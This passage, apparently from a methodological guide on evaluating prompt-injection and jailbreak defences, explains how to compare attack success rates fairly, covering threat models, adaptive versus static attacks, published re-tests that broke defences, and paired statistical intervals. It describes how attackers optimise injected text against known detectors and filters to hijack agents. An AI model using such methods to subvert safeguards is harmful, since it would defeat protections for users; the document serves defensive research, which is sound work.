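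The next step is to repeat the test with a higher limit. At temperature 0, rerunning only the 60 cut-off answers is usually enough, because the model should produce nearly the same first 512 tokens and then continue. At higher temperatures, a rerun gives a new answer, so replacing only the cut-off answers can bias the result. Suppose a model refuses briefly in 80% of attempts at a goal and gives a long harmful answer in the other 20%. If the developer keeps every short answer and replaces each long one with a single new attempt, the measured success rate will be 20% of 20%, or 4%, instead of 20%. Rerunning every goal at the higher limit avoids this bias, as does continuing each cut-off answer from its saved text.

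The developer can also use one run with a high limit to test lower limits. They can generate up to 4,096 tokens per answer, cut copies of the saved answers at 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and score each version with the same judge. If the rate stops changing well before 4,096 and few answers reach that limit, a higher one probably won't matter. This method assumes that the limit only cuts answers off and doesn't otherwise affect what the model writes.

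Two papers that both report "512 tokens" may have used different procedures. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, some researchers fix the number of tokens the model generates, while others fix the number the judge reads. The paper favours judging the full response, up to the point where the model ends its turn.

That is also a better aim than using the same limit for both systems. If one system answers in 200 tokens and the other reasons for 600 first, a 512-token limit cuts off only the second. A defence can create this difference, for example by making the model explain its decisions at greater length.

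### When the limit is part of the product

All of this assumes that the developer set the limit only for the test. If the product also stops every answer at 512 tokens, the 60 answers contain everything a user would see. The 4.0% is then the right figure for that system under the developer's other test conditions, and a rate measured at 4,096 tokens could include harmful content that no user would receive.

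Chouldechova and colleagues list the maximum number of tokens, the system prompt and the temperature among the settings that govern the target system. So a limit that the product enforces is part of the defended system, and the developer should describe it as part of the defence. If the developer added a filter and lowered the limit at the same time, they shouldn't credit the filter with the whole improvement. Testing the system with the same limit but without the filter would show how much the filter contributed.

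The test also has to match how the limit works in practice. If users can ask the product to continue, a limit on each answer doesn't restrict the whole conversation, and the harness should allow the same follow-up requests. If customers can raise the limit through an API, the lower setting doesn't protect them. An attacker who knows about the limit may adapt to it. Mazeika and colleagues warn that safeguards around a model are hard to assess without attacks designed for each one, which is one reason they left such safeguards out of their main comparison.

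A low output limit can cut off legitimate long reports and working code as easily as harmful answers, and a step limit can stop an agent halfway through a legitimate task. The developer should therefore measure utility with the product's limits in place.

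## Checking the attacker and the system under test

In the invented comparison, the developer ran a static attack, which wasn't tailored to this particular defence, and met 4.0% of the attacker's goals. The other team ran an adaptive attack that tried to beat the defence and met 22.0%.

### What a threat model has to record

For a comparison of attack success rates, the threat model comes down to seven parts:

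| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants the system to do |
| Knowledge of the defence | Nothing, a general description, or the full code and settings |
| Access to the model | The weights, the scores of possible outputs, or only the finished output |
| Queries | How many times the attacker may run the system or a copy of it |
| Turns | A single message or a conversation, and how long |
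| Ability to adapt | Whether the attacker may revise the attack after seeing responses |
| Entry point | Where hostile text can enter: the user's message, a web page, an email, a tool's output |

An attack's success rate can depend on its goal, even when the method stays the same. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked two small agents through text in a tool's output. Some goals needed one forbidden action, such as a payment, while others needed two, one to collect private data and one to send it out. Averaged over the defences, the attacks achieved 90% of the one-action goals and 68% of the two-action goals on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, and 87% and 57% on one built on Llama3-8B. A benchmark with a larger share of two-action goals would make the same defences look better.

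*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and internal state. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see either the model's scores for possible outputs or just the finished text.

Queries are easy to undercount. According to Nasr and colleagues, the automated attack GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce one short string. An attacker could run them all on a private copy of an open-weight model and then send the result to the real system once. A paper could honestly report this as one attempt per goal, although the attacker had far more practice than one who sent a prepared message.

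### Writing the threat model as a vector

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers ran into this problem before language models became the main target. An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, and an attack changes the picture slightly so that the program gets it wrong. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 such attacks and found that papers defined success differently. They summarised each definition in a vector of three numbers, each 0 or 1:

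$$W = [\,w_c,\; w_q,\; w_\epsilon\,]$$

Here $w_c = 1$ if the classifier must give a wrong label, $w_q = 1$ if the attacker must stay within a fixed number of queries, and $w_\epsilon = 1$ if the altered picture must stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Each is 0 if the paper's definition of success doesn't include that condition.

These are the reported results for three attacks on the same classifier, Inception v3. All three papers measured distance in the same way:

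| Attack | Reported success rate | Vector | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-ADMM | 98% | [1, 0, 0] | No limit |
| Square | 92.2% | [1, 0, 1] | 5 |
| P-RGF | 98.1% | [1, 0, 1] | About 16.4 |

ZO-ADMM has a higher success rate than Square, but the vectors show that Square had to keep its changes small and ZO-ADMM didn't, so the two rates can't be used to rank the attacks. The survey gives ZO-ADMM's rate as 100% in its text but 98% in its results table.

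Square and P-RGF have the same vector, even though P-RGF was allowed to change the picture more than three times as much. The vector records whether a limit existed but not what it was. A mismatch between vectors can therefore rule out a comparison, but a match isn't enough to justify one. Mahmood and Rathbun say that the strictest threat model also requires the values of the limits. The target has to match too. Under the same limit of 5, Square succeeded 99.3% of the time against another classifier, ResNet50.

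A developer can do the same for language models by listing the seven parts side by side for both tests, with values instead of zeros and ones. Even if the lists differ, a lower attack success rate for the defended system is good evidence when its attacker had at least as much knowledge, access, time and freedom to adapt as the other attacker, and aimed at the same goals through the same entry point. If one attacker had more queries and the other knew more about the defence, the developer can't tell from the lists which had the advantage.

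In the invented comparison, the attacker of the published system had more attempts and could adapt, so the developer's lower rate isn't good evidence.

### Why static attacks overstate a defence

A static test uses one attack, $a_0$, on every goal. An adaptive attacker with budget $B$ tries a series of attacks, $\mathcal{S}_B(g)$, on goal $g$, choosing each in the light of earlier failures. If $s(a,g) = 1$ means that attack $a$ meets goal $g$, the two rates are

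$$A_{\text{static}} = \Pr_g\big[s(a_0, g) = 1\big], \qquad A_{\text{adaptive}} = \Pr_g\big[s(a, g) = 1 \text{ for some } a \in \mathcal{S}_B(g)\big]$$

If the adaptive attacker starts with $a_0$, the second rate can't be lower than the first, apart from random variation. It can be far higher, because a defence can bring the first rate to zero by blocking only $a_0$. Everyone who builds a defence knows the attacks in a public benchmark, and some developers train their models on similar ones.

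Part of the difference comes from extra attempts, which raise the within-K rate even if the attacker learns nothing. But two of the re-tests show that knowledge of the defence has a separate effect. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 76% attack success rate against it using a search with no information about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

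Zhan and colleagues compared attack text that they had optimised against an undefended agent with text that they had optimised against the defence itself. They did this for a filter that rejects text resembling gibberish and for a defence that paraphrases incoming text before the agent reads it:

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
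| Gibberish filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Gibberish filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from automated optimisation, so even the first is a harder test than a list of old attacks. A developer who ran only that test on the Llama3-8B agent would report 8% for paraphrasing and could fairly describe the attack as optimised. That rate would still be 46 percentage points too low for an attacker who knew about the paraphrasing.

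### Two re-tests of published defences

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on the Vicuna-7B agent and six of them on the Llama3-8B agent. They used 100 of the 1,054 prompt injection cases in the InjecAgent benchmark and gave the attacker white-box access to the agent and the defence. Every adaptive attack had a success rate above 50%.

Without any defence, the benchmark's original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the first agent and 9% against the second. So the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the defended Llama3-8B agent than the original attacks did against the undefended one. Both the attack and the defence differ between these two results, so the comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agent weaker.

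One of the detectors in the study, a classifier trained to recognise injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent. It flagged 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna-7B agent and 10% on the Llama3-8B agent. The adaptive attacker can compute exactly how each change of wording affects the model and the detector. An outsider who can only send inputs to a commercial product can't do this, so the same attack might work less well there. Zhan and colleagues also scored only the agent's next one or two outputs, tested each defence separately and didn't measure how much the defences interfered with legitimate work.

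Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that change how the prompt presents untrusted text, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, it reached 100% on HarmBench.

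The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and mostly kept the benchmark from the original paper. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring. This design is well suited to refuting claims of robustness but not to ranking defences, and the researchers warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable with one another. The attack success rate was 71% for PIGuard, a filter, and above 90% for three similar filters, which is only weak evidence that PIGuard is the better filter.

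More than 500 people also attacked the defended systems in a competition. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the participants succeeded in 100%. The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it pools the efforts of many people. It shows that the search missed weaknesses that people could find, but not that a typical person would do better than the search.

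### The same defences under both kinds of attack

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran both kinds of attack on the same defended models. They tested seven published defences on AgentDojo with five static and six adaptive attacks. The table gives the highest rate of each kind against Qwen3-4B, with the rates that Nasr and colleagues reported for the same defences:

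| Defence | He and colleagues: highest static | He and colleagues: highest adaptive | Nasr and colleagues: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | over 95% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | over 90% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | different measure |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 76% or 95% |
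| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 96% |

The average for the seven defences rises from 21.7% to 41.8%, and their order changes. PIGuard has the second-lowest static rate, less than a quarter of Prompt Sandwiching's, but its adaptive rate is well above Prompt Sandwiching's. Someone choosing between the two by static rate would therefore pick the one that did worse against the adaptive attacks.

Not all of the rise comes from attackers finding ways around the defences. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, ten from each AgentDojo setting. They chose the 40 because an undefended model had already failed on them, and they rebuilt the set for each model. With no defence, the highest rate rises by 11.3 points, more than half of the 20.1-point rise for the defended models. Easier cases and a stronger attack can explain those 11.3 points without any weakness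 in the defences.

Averaging over the attacks gives a clearer result than taking the highest. Without a defence, the average is 33.3% for the static attacks and 32.1% for the adaptive ones, so the adaptive tests were no harder on an undefended model. Across the seven defences, the average rises from 12.9% under static attacks to 23.9% under adaptive ones. PIGuard's rises from 3.3% to 33.8%, while the averages for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching fall slightly. The static results therefore greatly overstated the effectiveness of some defences, but hardly overstated that of others.

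On the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average of the highest rates rose by 11.5 percentage points. The paper's figure of 15.8 is the average rise for the two models, also in percentage points, although the introduction gives it as a percentage.

Four of the adaptive attacks had modest stated limits on agent runs per case: 80 for two of them, 200 for the third and 260 for the fourth. The attack with 200 runs had the highest success rate in every row of the table, so a larger budget doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Although this attack was modelled on the search that Nasr and colleagues used, it succeeded in 25.0% of cases against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% in the earlier study. The cases, the attackers' resources and some of the models differed between the two studies. For MELON, the earlier study used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3-4B also leaves less room for high rates,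 since the strongest attack succeeded only 57.5% of the time with no defence.

A developer's result isn't comparable with a published figure just because both come from "an adaptive attack on AgentDojo". If the published figure for MetaSecAlign is 96% and the developer's own defence scores 30% under the weaker search, the new defence may still be worse, because MetaSecAlign scored 25.0% under that search.

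He and colleagues also tested their new defence, RETA. The highest adaptive rate against it on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three of the 40 cases. This is much better than any result in the table, but with only 40 cases the 95% interval is wide, at about 3% to 20%, and the people who designed the defence also ran the attacks. Nasr and colleagues encourage designers to attack their own work, since designers know best where it may be weak, and to make it easy for others to attack it too.

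### Defences that restrict actions by fixed rules

Every defence in these re-tests relies on a model to resist hostile text, recognise it, or behave in a way that reveals it. Other defences, such as Progent and CaMeL, let the agent read anything but check each action against rules before it takes effect. Progent uses a policy of permitted tool calls, and CaMeL uses a plan made in advance. An attacker who persuades the model still has to get a forbidden action past a check that doesn't rely on the model resisting the attack.

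The re-run of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues, in which static attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, also included an adaptive attack. They wrote it by hand to exploit the only part of Progent that uses a language model, the part that writes and updates the policy. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the static attack.

These rates are averages over three AgentDojo settings, and the office setting contributed nothing, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent. The other two settings moved in opposite directions:

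| Setting | No defence, static | Progent, static | Progent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A lower success rate under the adaptive attack suggests that the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the request from the policy writer also made it less forceful for the agent. They can't confirm this because they never ran the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. If it succeeded there in about 26% of cases, as the static attack did, 2.6% would be a good result for Progent, but if it succeeded in only 5%, the test would be little evidence of how well the defence works. Any adaptive test should also run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, as the study of seven defences did.

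Progent's developers had run adaptive tests with a stronger model, GPT-4o, and reported rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The two results agree, but they cover similar attacks. Neither the re-run nor the study of seven defences tested whether an attacker could do harm using only tool calls the policy allows, which is the obvious way around a list of permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues also did not run any attacks that used automated optimisation.

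CaMeL's developers report no successful injections within its threat model, but they also demonstrated two ways information could leak around its controls. Narisetty and colleagues leave an adaptive test of CaMeL to future work, and He and colleagues left CaMeL out because they saw no fair common test. On some benchmark tasks, planning in advance prevents the injection from having any effect, but on others it stops the agent from using data the user's task requires.

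Fixed rules also have drawbacks. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The evidence so far is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but it doesn't yet support a claim that they withstand a determined attacker. A developer who has such a defence should still report its static and adaptive rates separately.

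### One message or a whole conversation

The number of turns can change a ranking even when the goals, the judge and the models stay the same. Suppose system A complies with an attacker's first message 2% of the time, and with the next four 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. System B complies with the first message 10% of the time and with each later message 2% of the time. In a single-turn test, A looks five times as safe. Over five turns, the attacker succeeds about 70% of the time against A and 17% against B.

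Cisco's 2026 comparison of 15 models reportedly found that the models ranked differently under single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's models moved in the opposite direction from the general pattern, so no single correction would convert between single-turn and multi-turn rates.

If a multi-turn attack begins with the same message as the single-turn attack, and a success at any turn counts, its success rate can be lower than the single-turn rate only by chance. If a paper reports a lower multi-turn rate, the two tests probably used different opening messages or scored the conversations differently. A reader should then treat them as separate attacks rather than short and long versions of the same one.

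A single-turn test may be enough for a product that answers one question and keeps no history. But it leaves out most of what an attacker can do to a chatbot or an agent that keeps a memory between sessions. He and colleagues note that their tests cover one session at a time, whereas in practice an injection may remain in a document or a stored memory and affect the agent repeatedly.

### Which system the attacker faced

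Cisco's comparison also reportedly includes a model whose attack success rate was 88.3% with reasoning switched off and 43.5% with it on. That is a difference of 44.8 points between two settings of one model, and a table that listed only the model's name would hide it. "The system" in a security claim therefore needs a boundary, and there are three common ones:

| Boundary | What the test includes | What the rate describes |
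|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model with stated settings and instructions | How the model itself resists attacks |
| Model with safeguards | Also filters, detectors and checks on actions | How the model and its protection work together |
| Whole product | Also permissions, confirmation requests, account limits and monitoring | What an attacker faces in actual use |

Attack success rates can depend heavily on whether the tested system includes safeguards. For Claude Opus 5 working in a web browser, the reported rate was 3.70% without extra safeguards, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. If a competitor compared its own protected product with the 3.70%, or Anthropic compared its zero with another company's unprotected model, the comparison would be between a model with safeguards and one without them.

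The two figures also can't both be shares of the same 129 scenarios, since four broken scenarios would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. The 3.70% must be a share of something else, such as attempts. The improvement is still unlikely to be luck. If each of the 129 scenarios independently had a 3.7% chance of being broken, the chance that none would be broken would be less than 1%.

A measured rate of zero doesn't mean that the underlying rate is zero, either. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which customers use the browser agent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0% to 2.9%. The system the attacker practised on also matters. If someone developed the attacks against the unprotected model and then replayed them with the safeguards on, they would be a static test of the safeguards, even if they were an adaptive test of the model.

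Developers can't calculate the attack success rate for a protected system by multiplying the rates for its parts. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. Text that gets past one filter may well get past another that learned from similar examples, and an adaptive attacker looks for text that passes both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors.

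The whole product is the hardest boundary to test because it often includes a person. Some agents ask the user to confirm a payment before making it. A harness can treat every request as a block, which assumes that users always notice an attack, or as an approval, which assumes that they never do. Progent simulated a user who approved everything. This is the cautious choice for measuring the rest of the system, but it leaves out any attacks that a real user would have stopped. A developer who counts confirmation requests as blocked attacks should say so and report how often the requests interrupt legitimate work.

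### When a counter-result contradicts a published zero

The security vendor ClawSecure claimed in a press release to have contradicted a published attack success rate of 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. To judge a claim like this, a reader has to compare the surface (where hostile text could enter), the attacker and the system in the two tests.

Suppose the published zero came from a browser agent with all its safeguards on, and the vendor attacked the same model through a different agent program without them. The vendor's successes could be real and important to anyone who uses that program. They would refute a general claim such as "this model can't be hijacked" and show that the zero doesn't carry over to other ways of using the model. But they wouldn't contradict the zero itself, because the vendor wouldn't have repeated the test that produced it.

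If the surface, attacker and system all match, one verified success shows that the underlying rate isn't zero. The published count could still be correct, because with a true rate of 1%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would produce no successes about 27% of the time. To show that the original testers miscounted, someone would have to examine their saved runs.

A few successes don't give a rate comparable to the published one. If an attacker searches until something works and reports only the successes, there is no meaningful number of attempts to divide by. For the same reason, the counter-result can't show that Opus 4.7 is less secure than a rival model unless the same attacker put the same effort into attacking the rival.

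Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and a press release and a headline percentage don't contain enough information to settle it. The original test's report should state the scenarios, the attacker's budget and the safeguards that were active. The challenger should publish the same details, along with the exact version of the model, the agent program around it, the number of failed attempts and a record of each success that someone else can check.

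## Re-running the baseline under the same conditions

No calculation can correct for all five differences between the two tests in the invented comparison. The developer can instead do a matched re-run, which tests the published defence and the new one again under the same conditions.

### Deciding what to measure

The developer should first write down the claim, because it determines which models to test. If the claim is that the developer's whole system is harder to attack than another, each defence should be tested on the model it comes with. A claim that the defence itself works better requires testing both defences on the same model, since models differ widely in how often attacks succeed even with no defence added. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested plain injected instructions on ten models with no added defence and found attack success rates ranging from 31% for Claude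 Sonnet 4.5 to 92% for GPT-4o. A new defence on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore show a much lower attack success rate than a published defence on GPT-4o, even if the new defence blocked no attacks.

The claim being tested determines what to measure, including what counts as a successful attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept the user from noticing. A harness that counted every harmful action as a success would report a higher success rate from the same runs.

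In the invented comparison, the developer uses the published conditions: up to ten attempts per goal, an adaptive attacker, a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 4,096 tokens and the benchmark's judge. The developer aims to estimate the difference between the two systems' within-10 rates.

The developer should also decide in advance how many runs to do, how to treat time-outs and how to calculate the interval. Otherwise they can try several reasonable versions of the analysis and report the most favourable one. If two defences are equally good and each of five independent analyses has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, the chance that at least one does is 23%.

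### Reproducing the published figure

Next, the developer runs the published defence with its original code, model version and settings to check that the harness roughly reproduces the published result. They should take the target figure from the results table, because a paper's text can be wrong. For example, the text of *PIArena* gives attack success rates of 52% and 51% for a defence called DataFilter, but the results table lists those as utility figures and gives attack success rates of 22% and 37%.

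In the invented comparison, the re-run breaks the published defence on 81 of the 300 goals, or 27.0%, while the other team reported 66, or 22.0%. The other team published only a total, so the developer treats the two results as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{300} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{300}} \approx 0.035$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the five-point difference, from about −1.9 to 11.9 points. It includes zero, so the gap between 27.0% and 22.0% is compatible with sampling noise.

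That doesn't prove the developer set everything up correctly. Both tests used the same 300 goals, so only variation between runs could have produced the difference by chance. If the total hardly changes from run to run, 15 extra successes would point to a real difference in the set-up. Three or four more runs of the published defence would help show how much the total varies.

A developer who re-runs a published defence and gets a worse result than the published figure has little incentive to investigate, since that result makes their own defence look better. They may also have tuned their own defence carefully and run the other one at its default settings. If the published defence has an adjustable threshold, the developer should put as much effort into tuning it as their own, using goals that aren't in the test. They can also ask the original team to look at the logs.

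### Testing three systems in one harness

The harness should then run the undefended system, the published defence and the new defence on the same goals. The undefended run shows whether the attack works at all. Narisetty and colleagues left out that run in their adaptive test of Progent, so they couldn't tell whether a low attack success rate came from a strong defence or a weak attack. If the two defences run on different models, each model needs its own undefended run.

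PIArena is a public platform for this kind of test. It has separate modules for benchmarks, attacks, defences and scoring, so a developer can add a new defence and run it against the attacks already there. Geng and colleagues tested eight defences at their default settings, mostly on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. These are some of the averages over 13 datasets:

| Defence | Utility without an attack | Static attack, combined techniques | Static attack, plain instruction | Adaptive attack |
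|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

SecAlign++ cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 99% without a defence to 21%. PISanitizer, an earlier defence by Geng and others, looked better than SecAlign++ under the combined static attack but far worse under the adaptive one, which succeeded 86% of the time. The 86% is more credible because researchers have little reason to exaggerate a bad result for their own defence.

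A platform saves a developer from rebuilding every defence, but the results still depend on the tests it includes. In the same paper, PISanitizer cut attack success on AgentDojo from 42% to 7%, but on WASP, a benchmark of web pages with injected instructions, the rate went from 37% to 38%. Both tests used static attacks, and the WASP test used a single page from each case instead of a live website. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their own datasets may not fully reflect real use.

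### Giving each defence an attacker of equal effort

Nasr and colleagues observe that researchers often test defences with a fixed set of known attacks. Running the same set against both defences would match the conditions, but it would favour a defence designed with those attacks in mind. The attacks should therefore differ between the defences, but the attacker should have the same maximum number of agent runs per goal, the same computing power and working hours, and the same access to and information about each defence. An attacker that stops at the first success will use fewer runs in total against the weaker defence.

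Replaying attacks developed against one defence is a poor substitute for adapting attacks to the other. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a red-teaming competition run with Gray Swan and found that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. So if the developer adapted attacks only to the published defence, and it was the weaker one, few of those attacks would work on the new defence, which would look stronger than it is. After adapting attacks to each defence, the developer can try each successful attack on the other defence as an extra check, and report those results separately because they involve additional attempts.

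PIArena's adaptive attack uses one small model, Qwen3-4B, to write attacks on every defence and revise them based on its responses. That keeps the attacker's skill constant, but a general-purpose attacker may miss a weakness that a specialist would find. Developers who attack their own defence know it best but want it to withstand the attack. An outside team that gets the same fee for breaking either defence has no inside knowledge of either and no motive to favour one.

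The developer should also record how many goals the attacker has met at several points, such as after a quarter and half of the budget. If the number is still rising quickly when the budget runs out, a bigger budget would give a higher success rate and might change the ranking.

### Saving every response and measuring utility

For every attempt, including failures, the harness should save the input, the full response, the reason it ended, the judge's verdict and the model version. People can then rescore the test or look into a strange result.

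*PIArena* reports an average utility of 45% for SecAlign++ under the adaptive attack. In the results table, its utility averages about 83% on seven datasets and is exactly zero on the other six, all of which have long inputs. On one of those six, a set of questions about long documents, only 2% of attacks succeeded, and utility without an attack was 47%. The attack can hardly explain a fall to zero, especially as the undefended model and every defence with a reported figure also have zero utility on those six datasets. The zeros look like missing measurements, and checking the saved responses could confirm this.

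The developer should measure utility for all three systems, with and without an attack. Attention Tracker's 1% under the adaptive attack, for example, came with 15% utility when nobody was attacking. Geng and colleagues leave utility under attack blank for defences that detect injections, because a flagged document gets a refusal instead of an answer. A matched re-run should count each refusal as an unfinished task, since the user still doesn't get an answer.

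### Calculating the paired interval

In the invented comparison, the matched re-run gives these results:

| | New defence broken | New defence held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published defence broken | 33 | 48 | 81 (27.0%) |
| Published defence held | 12 | 207 | 219 |
| Total | 45 (15.0%) | 255 | 300 |

The attack success rate is 12 points lower for the new defence. Both defences faced the same goals, so the developer can compare them goal by goal. For each goal, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the published defence broke, −1 if only the new one did, and 0 if both broke or both held. With $n$ goals, of which $b$ broke only the published defence and $c$ only the new one, the average of the $d_i$ is

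$$\bar d = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{48-12}{300} = 0.12$$

Each of the $b + c$ non-zero values has a square of 1, so the variance of the $d_i$ is $(b+c)/n - \bar d^2$. The standard error of the average is therefore

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \bar d^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.0144}{300}} \approx 0.0249$$

The 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.0249, or about 7.1 to 16.9 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the new defence's lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

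Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, 5.6 to 18.4 points. Pairing helps because some goals are hard against both defences and others are easy against both, and comparing results goal by goal removes much of that variation. The paired interval depends on how many goals broke both defences, which can't be worked out from the totals alone. If all 45 goals that broke the new defence had also broken the published one, the interval would be 8.3 to 15.7 points. If no goal had broken both, it would be 4.8 to 19.2. So anyone who publishes a rate should also publish the result for each goal.

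The 12 goals that attacks achieved only against the new defence are worth examining. If they all involve stealing customer records, a buyer who mainly fears that kind of theft may prefer the published defence, even though attacks succeed against it more often overall.

The attack success rate to compare with 27.0% is 15.0%, not the earlier 4.0%. Using 4.0% would give a lead of 23 points, nearly twice the 12 points measured under matched conditions. The 4.0% is still a correct result for one static attempt per goal at temperature 0, and the developer can report it as that.

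### Why related goals widen the interval

The calculation assumes that results on different goals are independent. But a benchmark may contain several versions of the same request, and a defence that fails on one may fail on all of them. AgentDojo's original 629 cases reuse 27 injection tasks, so each task appears about 23 times on average.

If the goals come in groups of $m$, and the differences $d_i$ within a group have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

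$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 300 goals then give only as much information as 100 unrelated ones. These are the intervals for the same 12-point difference with different amounts of grouping:

| How the 300 goals are related | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 7.1 to 16.9 points |
| 60 groups of 5, correlation 0.5 | 3.6 to 20.4 points |
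| 30 groups of 10, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 to 23.4 points |
| 15 groups of 20, correlation 0.5 | −3.8 to 27.8 points |

In the last row, the developer could no longer rule out that the two defences are equally good.

A developer who knows the groups can add up the $d_i$ in each one and calculate the standard error from how much the group totals vary, without guessing the correlation. With few groups this estimate is still rough, so the interval should extend somewhat more than 1.96 standard errors on each side.

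An adaptive attacker can also make the results on different goals depend on each other. If the attacker finds one technique that works and reuses it on every goal, a single lucky discovery may produce dozens of successes. Another attacker with the same budget might not have found it. The developer can check for this by rerunning the whole attack from scratch a few times.

### Performance on these goals or on goals of this kind

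Even the widest of these intervals doesn't specify the population the result is about. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that might have been in it.

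The same distinction works for attack success rates. Let $w_g$ be the chance that the attacker meets goal $g$ in one full test, here with up to ten attempts. If the developer runs the full test $R$ times on $n$ unrelated goals, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{these goals}} = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{w(1-w)}}{nR}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{goals of this kind}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(w) + \frac{\overline{w(1-w)}}{R}\right)}$$

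The bar means an average over goals. The term $w(1-w)$ reflects random variation between runs on the same goal, which averages out over repeated runs. The term $\text{Var}(w)$ reflects differences between goals, and only adding more goals can reduce its effect.

Suppose the new defence's 15.0% came from 100 goals with a 45% chance of being met and 200 with no chance. The margins of error for that rate would be:

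| Full test runs | Margin for these 300 goals | Margin for goals of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 point | ±2.6 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±2.4 points |

After 100 runs, the developer knows almost exactly how the system does on this benchmark but has learned little more about how it would do on new goals of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can use the narrower margin to claim that its defence did better on this benchmark, but a claim about attacks of this kind needs the wider one. The paired interval of 7.1 to 16.9 points is of the wider kind because it treats the 300 goals as a sample.

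Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty together. It can give narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across items. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so its performance on security tests is still unknown.

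Their model also separates inconsistency within an item from differences between items. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one task than on the other. Two defended systems could also have similar averages but differ in consistency, and an attacker who can retry would gain more from the less consistent one.

No statistical model can make a list of goals representative. Researchers write benchmark goals by hand or filter them from competitions, so "goals of this kind" means goals the same people would have produced in the same way, and real attackers may have different goals.

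### When no attack succeeds

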